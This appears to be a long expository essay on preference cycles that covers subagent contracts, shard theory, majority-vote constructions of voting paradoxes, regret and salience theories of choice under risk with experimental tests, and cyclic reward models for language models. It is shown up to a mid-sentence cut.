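Wentworth had argued four years earlier, using financial markets as an example, that any unexploitable agent with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of subagents with vetoes. He withdrew part of this argument in the later essay because Nate Soares persuaded him that the subagents would do better by making a contract. John could agree to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

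This contract could be unfair to one of them if some offers come up more often than others. The essay's solution is to make each concession take effect only with a certain probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them like. If an agent's subagents make such contracts, the agent will come to behave as if it had a single utility function, and its choices will show neither cycles nor gaps.

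The argument has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. The two subagents must agree on which offers are likely, and in the simple version they plan ahead when making the contract but not when trading. They must also be able to make binding agreements, which is a strong assumption about something like a person's taste for mushrooms. Gaps in preferences also need not come from subagents, since someone may not know enough to compare two options.

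### What shard theory predicts

Shard theory is a research programme on how trained agents, including people, acquire values. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations in a neural network that become active in particular contexts and steer behaviour. A reward strengthens the shards that led to it. In the standard example, a baby who has enjoyed the taste of juice develops a juice shard, which pushes it to drink juice in situations like those where it has done so before.

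LawrenceC, who summarised the theory in nine theses, writes that active shards make "bids" to a planner, but that the theory doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. It therefore makes no prediction about cycles until someone adds a rule. If each shard ranks all the options consistently, the main possibilities are these:

| How the bids combine | What to expect |
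|---|---|
| Sum with fixed weights | No cycles |
| Sum with weights that depend on outside circumstances, such as hunger | No cycles while the circumstances stay the same |
| Sum with weights that depend on the pair on offer | Possible cycles, which recur on repetition |
| Majority vote of the shards | Possible cycles, which recur on repetition |
| One shard at a time, drawn at random with fixed probabilities | Occasional cycles, which seldom recur |
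| Every shard has a veto | Refusal to swap in either direction |

In LawrenceC's toy example, the agent follows one shard at a time, with a probability that depends on the shard's strength. Shards that plan strategically grow stronger with training, and the chance of following any other shard falls towards zero. If a single shard comes to dominate, the agent should cycle less as training goes on. The assumption that each shard ranks all the options may also be too strong, because some shards may be little more than reflexes that are inactive most of the time, and these are not criteria in the strict sense.

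*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes keeping the theory testable by requiring a model of an agent's shards to include a consistent function from contexts to bids. The model fails if no such function predicts the agent's behaviour, or if the function merely lists what the agent did in each situation. A model that explained a cycle by assigning separate weights to each pair, with no further pattern, would fail for the second reason.

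The best evidence for something like shards comes from a network that solves mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When experimenters put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

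They also found 11 channels inside the network that track the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11% of cases.

Even without a preference cycle, these experiments are good evidence that one network can have more than one goal. But they reveal little about how the goals combine, because a fixed rule that scored each destination partly by its distance would also favour the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and it would never cycle. Testing for cycles would require at least three destinations, offered two at a time.

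## Whether cycles can show how many criteria there are

Suppose a person's preferences cycle because they choose whichever option most of their criteria favor. A cycle without ties then needs at least three criteria. Two criteria either agree or tie on any pair of options, and the results they agree on can't form a cycle, because each criterion's ranking would then contain the same cycle. More complicated records of choices sometimes need more than three criteria, which suggests that an experimenter with enough options could work out how many criteria someone has.

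### Any pattern can come from a vote

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise results whatsoever, even if every voter ranks the options consistently. A simple construction uses two orders for each pair. To make A beat B among four options, take these two:

- A, B, C, D
- D, C, A, B

Both orders put A above B but disagree about the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Two more orders can settle the next pair in the same way without changing the result for the first, and so on until every pair has the desired winner.

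For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the construction gives six orders:

| Desired result | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ABC | CAB |
| B over C | BCA | ABC |
| C over A | CAB | BCA |

Each desired result wins by four votes to two. The six orders are those of Condorcet's three voters, each appearing twice, so three orders would have been enough. For n options, the construction uses two orders for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, or n(n−1) in total. With 50 options that means 2,450 orders, and each result wins by 1,226 votes to 1,224, the narrowest margin possible without a tie.

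If someone always chooses the same option from a given pair, no pattern of choices can refute the claim that she chose by majority vote among some number of criteria. The claim can be tested only if it limits the number of criteria.

The criteria themselves may be inconsistent. In *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, Shelah considered voters whose pairwise preferences all follow the same pattern, which may contain cycles, but with the options relabelled in any way. Enough of these voters can produce every possible majority pattern, unless each option in the voters' own pattern beats exactly half of the others. This exception can't arise with an even number of options, because each option then has an odd number of rivals. Voters who all have cyclic preferences can therefore produce a transitive result, and a cycle in someone's choices doesn't prove that consistent rankings produced it.

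### How many orders a pattern needs

McGarvey's construction uses more orders than necessary. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 orders are enough for n options, or 52 for 50 options, as Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues recount in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*.

In *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, Erdös and Moser further reduced the number of orders needed by using each pair of orders to settle several results at once. Suppose A, B and C should each beat D and E. The orders ABCDE and CBAED agree on all six of those results and cancel on everything else. Erdös and Moser proved that large patterns contain large blocks of this kind, and that the same two orders can handle several separate blocks. By repeatedly removing blocks, they showed that a constant times n/log n orders is always enough. This number grows more slowly than Stearns's,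 but its constant is so large that Stearns's is smaller for any realistic number of options.

No construction can use fewer than about n/log n orders, up to a constant factor, because fewer orders could not produce every pattern. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, so there are 2^1225 possible patterns without ties. There are 50! ways to rank the options, or about 2^214. Five orders can therefore produce at most about 2^1071 patterns, which is fewer than one in 10^46 of the total.

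This means that nearly all patterns on 50 options need at least six orders. In fact they need at least seven, because five orders can produce any tie-free pattern that six can. If six orders produce no ties, every winner has at least four votes to two, so removing any one order still leaves a majority of at least three to two.

Someone who tosses a coin for each of the 1,225 pairs will therefore almost certainly produce a pattern that needs seven or more orders, even though she has no criteria. A large minimum number of orders is good evidence of many criteria only if random choice is an unlikely explanation.

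### Three orders and five orders

The counting argument proves that difficult patterns exist but doesn't identify them. For small numbers of options, computers can check every pattern. Bachmeier and colleagues turned the question of whether k orders can produce a given pattern into a logical formula whose variables represent how each order ranks each pair. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. Any solution gives the k orders.

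They found that three orders can produce every pattern on up to seven options. On eight options there are 6,880 patterns, not counting relabelled versions of the same pattern, and three orders can produce all but 96 of them. Five orders were enough for every pattern on up to ten options.

In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) extended the last result to 12 options and found patterns on 22 options that five orders can't produce.

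| Number of orders | Can produce every pattern on | Cannot produce some pattern on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 options | 3 options |
| 3 | up to 7 options | 8 options |
| 5 | up to 12 options, possibly more | 22 options, possibly fewer |

May's experiment had only three marriage partners, so it could not have shown that any student had more than three criteria. To show that more than three votes are necessary, an experimenter must ask about at least eight options, which form 28 pairs, and the answers must match one of the 96 rare patterns. Showing that more than five are necessary takes at least 13 options, which form 78 pairs.

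The result can also depend on a single answer. One of the patterns that Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan studied has 23 options, each of which beats exactly 11 others. Bachmeier and colleagues could not determine after six weeks of computing whether five orders could produce it. The newer search places one option at a time in all five orders and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five orders can't produce the pattern. But reversing any one of the pattern's 253 results makes five orders enough, so one careless answer could hide the only evidence of a sixth and seventh vote.

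Even without errors, finding the minimum can be hard. Brandt and Frank (2026), in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, proved that deciding whether three orders can produce a pattern is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all large patterns, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also showed that three orders can produce a pattern exactly when each result can be given one of three colours so that every cycle contains all three. The colours stand for the criteria, and each result takes the colour of the criterion that votes against it, if there is one. Every cycle contains all three colours because each criterion is an order with no cycles of its own, so it must vote against at least one result in every cycle.

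Some simpler checks can rule out a small number of orders. If three orders produced a pattern, it must contain a group of at most three options such that every option outside the group loses to at least one in it. A pattern with no such group needs more than three orders. Patterns from few orders also contain large sets of options that are free of cycles. Shapira and Yuster (2026), in *On Ramsey Properties of k-Majority Tournaments*, report that when three orders produce a pattern on n options, the largest such set has at least roughly √n options, whereas only about log n is guaranteed for an arbitrary pattern.

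### Why the number is only a minimum

In elections, we know the number of voters, so we can see how far the minimum can be from the true number. Bachmeier and colleagues examined 354 tie-free patterns from PrefLib, a collection of real preference data that includes elections, film ratings and Formula 1 results. PrefLib's data sets have between four and 44,000 voters. A single order could reproduce 294 of the patterns, and three orders could reproduce another 58. Five orders were enough for one of the remaining two, which had 240 options. The solver did not finish the other, which had 242, within a day.

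Their simulations had a similar result. When 51 voters ranked 21 options at random, the majority patterns needed an average of only 4.5 orders. When voters preferred options closer to them on a two-dimensional map, the average was 2.9.

The minimum can be much too low because opposite orders cancel out. If someone has Condorcet's three criteria, each comparison in her cycle is decided by two votes to one. If she had two more criteria, one with the order ABC and the other CBA, each option in every pair would gain one vote. The results would become three to two, with the same winners. Adding more opposite pairs wouldn't change the winners either, so she would make the same choices with three criteria, five or 55.

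A person can plausibly hold opposite criteria. Someone choosing a holiday might want somewhere familiar and also somewhere new, and those two wishes would rank the destinations in opposite orders.

The minimum is also a number of votes, which may be larger than the number of criteria. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's companion paper, *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), distinguishes the voters from the distinct orders among them. If someone gives health two votes and price, comfort and looks one vote each, she has five votes but only four criteria. A pattern that needs five votes therefore shows only that she has at least four criteria. Three criteria can't produce it, whatever their weights, because if there are no ties, either one criterion always decides or any two outvote the third.

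### What choice frequencies add

If someone makes each choice by a vote among all her criteria, repeating the questions tells us nothing more about how many criteria she has. If she instead draws one criterion at random for each choice, repeating the questions shows how often she chooses each option, but that still may not determine the number of criteria.

Suppose she chooses each option in every pair half the time. She might follow the order ABC half the time and its reverse, CBA, the other half. But she would choose with the same frequencies if she used all six possible orders, each a sixth of the time.

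Cyclic majorities can be just as ambiguous. Suppose she takes A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each. Both of these mixtures fit:

| Order | Mixture of four orders | Mixture of six orders |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40% | 26.7% |
| BCA | 20% | 26.7% |
| CAB | 20% | 26.7% |
| CBA | 20% | 6.7% |
| ACB | 0% | 6.7% |
| BAC | 0% | 6.7% |

In both columns, the orders that put A above B add up to 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. With three options, four orders are enough to reproduce any pairwise frequencies that a mixture can produce. This limits what researchers can infer from the number of component rankings they fit to a language model's choices.

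There is an exception when she makes each choice in the cycle two thirds of the time. The three frequencies then add up to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows, and the only mixture of rankings that fits is ABC, BCA and CAB in equal shares. But a small sampling error would hide this, and two criteria that rank the options identically would still look like one.

With ten options, frequencies of at least two thirds don't imply that three orders could produce the pattern of choices. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 1,013 patterns that no three orders can produce by majority vote, even though a mixture of orders can choose the winner of every pair at least two thirds of the time.

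When there are many options, usually no mixture can favour every winner strongly. Alon's *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* proves that, for n options, some mixture can always produce a given pattern with every winner ahead by a margin at least proportional to 1/√n, and that for most patterns no mixture can do substantially better. So someone who draws her criteria at random and has a typical, complicated pattern must choose almost evenly on at least some pairs. If she almost always chooses the same way on every pair, she isn't drawing her criteria at random, however many she has.

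### Several rationales and several selves

Economists have also asked how many rankings could explain a person's choices under other rules for combining them. In a model that Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed in 2002, a choice counts as explained if at least one of the person's rankings puts the chosen option first among those on offer, with no voting across rankings.

In this model, two rankings are enough to account for any pattern of choices between pairs, because for each pair, either a ranking or its reverse puts the winner first. A cycle therefore needs only two rankings, compared with three in a majority vote. The number needed depends on how the rankings determine the choice, and it may not be possible to infer this from the choices alone.

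The model needs more rankings when people choose from larger sets. If someone has chosen one option from every possible subset of n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough, and Kalai and his coauthors showed that for large n nearly all possible records of choices need that many. Here too, someone choosing at random would appear to have many rationales.

Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied models in which a person has several selves, each with its own utility function. A choice can depend on how strongly each self prefers an option as well as on how it ranks the options, and the rule for combining the utilities can change with the options available. They showed that, for a broad class of these models, about five selves per inconsistency are generally enough to explain a person's choices. Without a limit on the number of selves, such models can therefore fit almost any behaviour, just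 as majority voting can fit almost any choices between pairs.

These results are most useful for comparing explanations that use the same rule. If three rankings explain a long record of choices, and a record of that length would usually need many more, that is some evidence for the explanation, because three rankings could explain only a small share of the possible records of that length.

### What would make the number recoverable

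If someone draws one ranking at random for each choice, also asking her repeatedly to choose one option from all three can be enough to distinguish two rankings from six. She never chooses B if she splits evenly between ABC and CBA, but she chooses it a third of the time if she uses all six orders equally.

With the same question, we can work out how often she draws each order in any mixture of orders on three options. CAB is the only order in which A beats B without coming first overall, so its frequency is how often she takes A over B minus how often she takes A from all three. Similar subtractions give the other five frequencies. The method assumes that she draws each order with the same probability whether she is choosing from two options or three, which might not be true if a third option makes her think differently.

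It fails with four options, even if she chooses repeatedly from every possible set. Compare these mixtures:

- ABCD half the time and BADC half the time
- ABDC half the time and BACD half the time

A person might use two rankings equally often, one placing the options in the order A, B, C, D and the other in the order B, A, D, C. She would then choose A and B equally often when both are available, always take A or B when only one of them is available, and choose C and D equally often when neither is. She would choose with the same frequencies if her two rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, or if she used all four rankings equally often. Someone who chooses with these frequencies might therefore have two rankings or four.

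Asking for complete rankings avoids the problem if she uses one criterion for the whole ranking. The experimenter can then count how often each order appears. Pairwise questions work equally well if she keeps the same criterion for a whole round, because her answers in each round then give one order. If she draws a new criterion for every question, the rounds contain no more information than the choice frequencies for each pair.

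If the criteria vote jointly, the experimenter needs to know something about them to count them. Suppose each one follows a single attribute, as in May's explanation of his results, and partner A beats B on intelligence and wealth but loses on looks. If the experimenter makes A poorer than B and changes nothing else, someone who gives each attribute one vote will switch to B. If the person doesn't switch, wealth doesn't have the vote this explanation requires. Repeating the test for each attribute, on a pair where its vote would be decisive, shows which attributes have a vote and so how many criteria there are.

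Even this would miss two criteria that depend on the same attribute in opposite directions, such as a wish to save money and an equally strong wish to spend it. In a joint vote they cancel on every pair of options, so no experiment that changes only the options could reveal them. To detect them, an experimenter would have to weaken one without weakening the other.

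## How a single evaluator can cycle

A weighted sum rules out cycles because each option gets its score before the comparison starts. A chooser could instead score the pair directly. Her score v(x,y) is how strongly she favours x over y, and she takes x when it is positive. Swapping the options only reverses the sign, so v(x,y) = −v(y,x), a property called skew-symmetry. If v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), she is using fixed scores and can't cycle. But the definition also allows v(A,B), v(B,C) and v(C,A) to all be positive, and then her choices form a cycle.

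### Shafer's representation

The economist Wayne Shafer proved in 1974 that a function of this kind can represent a consumer's preferences between bundles of goods even if those preferences are not transitive. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), the result requires the preferences to be complete, continuous and strictly convex. Strict convexity means roughly that if the consumer finds two bundles each at least as good as a third, she prefers a blend of the two to the third.

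For a short list of options, setting v to 1 for the winner of each pair and −1 for the loser reproduces any record of choices without ties. McGarvey's theorem shows that majority voting can also produce any such record, so every one could come from either a single evaluator or a committee. The single-evaluator explanation becomes testable only when a theory restricts v, and the best-known theories that do so concern gambles.

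### Three theories of choice between gambles

Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, from 1982, compares every prize in one gamble with every prize in the other. If L(x) is the chance that gamble L pays x, and M(y) the chance that gamble M pays y, then

V(L,M) = Σₓ Σᵧ L(x) M(y) v(x,y)

and she takes L when V is positive. "Bilinear" means that V is linear in the probabilities of each gamble. With v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), the formula reduces to expected utility, the standard theory, in which each gamble is worth the average utility of its prizes. Fishburn's psychological claim is modest: how good a prize seems may depend on what the other gamble could have paid.

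Suppose she only wants to end up with more than the other gamble would have paid, so v is 1 when x is larger and −1 when y is. Each of these gambles pays one of its three prizes with equal probability:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | £2, £4, £9 | £5 |
| B | £1, £6, £8 | £5 |
| C | £3, £5, £7 | £5 |

A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. V is therefore 1/9 in each comparison, and she cycles while pursuing one goal. Butler and Pogrebna later tested people with lotteries built on this principle.

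Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory, also from 1982, starts from a feeling. Someone who wins £10 and learns that the other bet would have paid £30 regrets her choice, and she takes this into account beforehand. She therefore compares the bets state by state, where a state is one way the draw might turn out:

V(X,Y) = Σₛ p(s) Ψ(xₛ, yₛ)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and xₛ and yₛ are what the two bets pay in that state. The original theory defines Ψ(x,y) as Q(u(x) − u(y)) for some increasing function Q. A more general version, from 1987, defines it as M(x,y) − M(y,x), where M(x,y) is the utility of having x while missing out on y. The important assumption is regret aversion, which means that one large regret is worse than two smaller ones that span the same gap. Formally, if x is more than y and y is more than z, then Ψ(x,z) is greater than Ψ(x,y) + Ψ(y,z).

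Take three equally likely states and these bets:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £20 | £10 |
| B | £20 | £10 | £30 |
| C | £10 | £30 | £20 |

Let utility be money in tens of pounds, and let Q square each difference while keeping its sign.

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2/3 |
| B against C | 1 | −4 | 1 | −2/3 |
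| C against A | −4 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |

She chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each time, she gives up two chances of being £10 better off to avoid one chance of being £20 worse off.

The three bets offer the same chances of the same prizes. Fishburn's formula ignores which prizes occur together, so it gives zero for every pair of these bets. However, Loomes and Sugden showed that the general version of regret theory is equivalent to Fishburn's when the gambles' outcomes are independent of each other.

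Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012, explains the same kind of choice by attention. People notice states in which the two prizes contrast strongly, and give those states too much weight. In the smooth version of the theory,

V(X,Y) = Σₛ p(s) f(σ(xₛ, yₛ)) [u(xₛ) − u(yₛ)]

where σ measures the contrast and f is an increasing function. This supplies a rule for weights that change with the pair. Suppose σ is the gap between the prizes divided by their sum, and f leaves it unchanged. For A against B, the three states then get weights of 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2, and V is (1/5 + 1/3 − 1)/3, or about −0.16. The other two comparisons give the same figure, so the bets cycle in the same direction as under regret theory. Landry and Webb's model also divides differences by sums, but it doesn't then multiply by the difference again, and with the same numbers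 it produced the opposite cycle.

The formulas of regret theory and salience theory overlap almost entirely, though the two seem to describe different mental processes. Herweg and Müller showed in 2021 that smooth salience theory is a special case of general regret theory, and that the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory under one further mild condition. A preference cycle that fits one theory is therefore poor evidence against the other.

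### Which way regret cycles run

General regret theory rules out some cycles. If X pays at least as much as Y in every state and more in some, anyone who prefers Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think this may be the only systematic limit on the intransitivity the theory allows. For suitably chosen bets, though, the theory also predicts the direction of any cycle.

Suppose that the states rank the bets as Condorcet's voters did, with A paying most in state 1 and C least, and the orders BCA and CAB in states 2 and 3. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, state 1 contributes

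Ψ(a,b) + Ψ(b,c) − Ψ(a,c)

where a, b and c are the payments in that state. Regret aversion makes this negative, and the same argument applies to the other two states. The three values of V therefore have a negative sum, so they can't all be positive. Any cycle has to be B over A, C over B, A over C, which is the reverse of what a majority vote among the states would give.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested this prediction. They wanted to explain preference reversal, a well-known pattern in which people choose a fairly safe bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some economists blamed the methods for eliciting prices. The experiment therefore asked for no prices at all and used a sure or likelier payment as the third option. One set of three looked like this:

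| Bet | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| B | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| C | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Someone who squares differences in pounds chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Of the 100 people who saw these bets, 28 made choices that formed this cycle and one made choices that formed the reverse cycle.

Two hundred people each answered questions about five such sets, then played one randomly selected choice for real money. They could look through the whole booklet and revise their answers. Ninety-eight people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the other, and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled. Of the 1,000 sets of three answers, 169 formed the predicted cycle and 35 the reverse.

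Loomes and colleagues argued that random error should produce both cycles equally often, which is true of people who are indifferent but not necessarily of people with definite rankings. The most common pattern by far was the ranking CBA, which becomes the predicted cycle if one answer changes. Of the 796 transitive sets of answers, 577 were one answer away from the predicted cycle and 219 from the reverse. If errors were equally likely on every question, they would therefore favour the predicted cycle by about two and a half to one. The actual ratio was nearly five to one, so error of this simple kind explains only part of the asymmetry. Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and could not reject transitive preferences when they allowed error rates to vary more flexibly. Starmer and Sugden found the same asymmetry in 1998.

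Another possible explanation is how the choices are laid out. People tend to give an outcome more weight when it appears as two separate events than as one event with the same total probability, an effect psychologists call event-splitting. In the set above, a table comparing A with B needs three columns, and B's £7.50 fills two of them. A table comparing B with C needs only two columns, so B's £7.50 can appear once, with a 70% chance. If splitting makes B look better against A than against C, a person could choose B over A, C over B and A over C without feeling any regret.

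### A test fitted to each person

*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) removed this problem by showing the same number of states in every comparison and never splitting or merging them. It also addressed another weakness of earlier experiments, which gave everyone the same bets. People value money differently, so bets that should make one person cycle may not have that effect on another.

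They began by measuring the utility of money for each of 54 students. A student might say that a one-third chance of €33 with €11 otherwise was as good as a one-third chance of €20 with €16 otherwise. The step from €20 to €33 then exactly makes up for the drop from €16 to €11. They repeated the question starting from €33 to find the next amount, and continued until each student had six amounts, x₀ to x₅, separated by equal steps in utility.

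Further questions measured regret aversion. After four students were excluded for apparently confused answers, 35 of the remaining 50 showed it and 15 showed the opposite. The students then chose between bets made from their own amounts, such as these, with three equally likely states:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

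A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in the other two. B compares with C in the same way, and C with A. Any student who is even slightly regret-averse should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Across 14 sets of three bets, only 28 of the students' 700 sets of answers formed the predicted cycle, and 45 formed the reverse cycle. In simulations of regret-averse students who made errors, more than 25% of the sets of answers formed cycles, and about half did under the more realistic assumptions. In nearly all the sets, the three bets had equal expected utility, so a student who cared only about expected utility would have chosen at random and cycled a quarter of the time. The actual rate of about 10% suggests that the students had transitive reasons for preferring some of the bets.

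Prospect theory, which scores each gamble separately but distorts the probabilities, predicted the choices better. Distorted probabilities could also account for the curvature that looked like regret aversion in the earlier questions. However, among students whose measured curvature differed clearly from a straight line, the direction of the few cycles did tend to match it, which is some evidence for regret. Baillon and colleagues also note that they measured regret with two-prize gambles but tested it with three-prize ones, which may have been complicated enough that people used shortcuts. Even so, this is the stronger of the two experiments on whether regret causes cycles, because it measured each person's regret aversion separately and kept the layout constant. It makes event-splitting a plausible source of many of the earlier cycles.

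### Preference models in machine learning

Engineers who train language models on people's preferences face the same choice between scoring options and scoring pairs. The usual reward model, based on Bradley–Terry, gives each response to a prompt one score, r, and predicts that people will prefer x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Such a model can't represent a cycle. A model that reads both responses together can represent one, but ranking many responses then requires a separate run for every pair, and the order in which the responses appear affects the result.

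Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a compromise that they call a general preference model. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a fixed formula compares the lists. With two numbers per response, the formula is

v(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

and the probability that x wins is σ(v(x,y)). If the second number is always 1, this becomes x₁ − y₁, which is the ordinary reward model. If the responses lie on a circle of radius 1, v is the sine of the angle from x round to y. Put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, and each beats the next with v = 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. The three probabilities add up to 2.11. No mixture of rankings can exceed 2, so a single evaluator of this kind can produce choices that alternation between criteria cannot.

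Longer lists add up the results from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to reproduce any skew-symmetric scores among k responses. To test the model, they took responses rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and built cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The new model predicted every preference correctly. The ordinary reward model got between 50% and 63% right, and could have reached at most 67%, because fixed scores can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

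We know these cycles came from several criteria applied one at a time, but a single evaluator still reproduced them perfectly. Reproducing a set of preferences with a single evaluator therefore can't show that a single evaluator produced them.

We can't infer the number of criteria from the number of planes either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate planes may capture separate aspects of quality, such as correctness or style. But with three options, one plane can reproduce any set of scores, including the margins of a vote among fifty criteria, if the points can lie at different distances from the centre.

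### Separating a ranking from a cycle

One plane has a limitation when there are more options. Suppose a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle. They would all have to lie within the half-turn that follows it on the circle, but responses within half a turn of each other form a ranking, with no cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a second plane solves this problem for some cycles, but that no fixed number of planes solves it for all of them. Their own model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic formula:

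v(x,y) = [r(x) − r(y)] + xᵀWy

In the second term, x and y are the embeddings and W is a skew-symmetric matrix. This term generalises x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ to embeddings with more than two numbers. A response with a high enough reward can now beat all the others, even if they form a cycle.

The model relies on a theorem that any skew-symmetric v splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part comes from each option's average score against all the options, counting zero against itself. If A beats B by 5, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1, the averages are 2 for A and −1 for both B and C.

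| Comparison | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C against A | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The choices follow the ranking ABC, so the winners alone show no cycle. Yet each of the three steps around the loop adds 2, which fixed scores could never do. The absence of a preference cycle is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator uses fixed scores. The split also depends on which options go into the averages, so adding a fourth option could change both parts.

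On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several responses, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model as its base, and the best simpler alternative scored 56.4%. With a larger base model, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. These gains are small, and they don't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The second term is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for embeddings of length 1. The second term then includes a fixed score for each response, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture some of the transitive signal.

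### When states and attributes look the same

Regret theory and Tversky's additive-difference model have the same form. With three states or three attributes, and payoffs measured in utility, they are:

- Regret: p₁Q(x₁ − y₁) + p₂Q(x₂ − y₂) + p₃Q(x₃ − y₃)
- Additive differences: f₁(x₁ − y₁) + f₂(x₂ − y₂) + f₃(x₃ − y₃)

Setting each f equal to the matching p times Q turns one model into the other. Baillon and colleagues cite Fishburn's 1992 proof that Tversky's model follows from a general model of regret if the chooser treats all states alike.

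The bets that paid £30, £20 and £10 in different orders use the same numbers as the options that cycled in Tversky's model under squared differences. If the columns are states of the world, we would naturally say that the chooser wants one thing, money, and dislikes regret. If they are intelligence, looks and wealth, we would naturally say that she has three criteria. Her choices and the calculation are the same in both cases. The experimenter knows what the columns mean, but the record of choices doesn't include that information.

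An experimenter can learn more by changing the columns in that example, where bet A pays more in states 1 and 2 and bet B pays more in state 3. The three choosers to compare are the regret-averse one, one who counts the columns in which each bet is ahead, and one whose criteria (average prize, safety and so on) apply to each bet's overall chances.

| Version of the choice | Regret, squared | Counts columns | Judges overall chances |
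|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely states | B | A | no preference |
| State 3 has a 10% chance, the others 45% each | A | A | A |
| State 3 appears as three equal columns with the same total chance | B | B | no preference |
| B's prizes rearranged to match A's in every state | no preference | no preference | no preference |

Changing the probabilities reverses the preference between A and B only for the regret-averse person, and splitting a state reverses it only for the person who counts columns. The third person can't have a stable cycle among the original three bets, because they offer the same chances of the same prizes, so all her criteria tie. If people did cycle reliably on those bets, a vote among criteria like hers could not be the reason.

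Attributes have no probabilities, so their weights are harder to vary by a known amount. An experimenter could instead swap two columns for both options, so that the gap between the options in intelligence becomes the gap in looks and vice versa. Swapping the columns of two equally likely states never changes the regret total, but swapping two attributes can change the choice if the person treats intelligence and looks differently. A changed choice would therefore be evidence against a single function applied to every column. An unchanged choice would be consistent with a single function, but also with several criteria that happen to have equal weight.

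## How selective attention during a decision produces cycles

People rarely take in everything about two options at once. Someone comparing two holidays might think about the weather, then the price, then the food, while keeping a running impression of each. If at each step she gives less weight to whichever holiday looks worse, her preferences can cycle.

### Adding up evidence over time

Psychologists and neuroscientists describe such choices with sequential-sampling models. In these models, the chooser takes a series of noisy samples of each option and adds them to a running total for that option. She chooses the first option whose total reaches a set level or, if time runs out before then, the option with the larger total. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* considers both stopping rules for monkeys judging the direction of moving dots.

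Taking more samples makes the choice more accurate, because some of the noise averages out. Suppose samples of one option average 100 and samples of the other average 95, each with a standard deviation of 10. The better option comes out ahead 64% of the time with one sample of each, and 89% with twelve of each. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* found clear evidence that three of its human subjects added samples up, rather than waiting for one extreme sample and ignoring the rest.

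In many of these models, part of each total fades at every step, which is called leak, so later samples count for more. When the options have several attributes, the models usually have the chooser attend to one attribute at a time.

### Discounting the weaker input

The step that produces cycles comes from work by Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, in *Salience driven value integration explains decision biases and preference reversal* (2012), whose participants chose between rapid streams of numbers. Their model gave numbers more or less weight according to their rank. The later version, called selective integration, repeats four steps:

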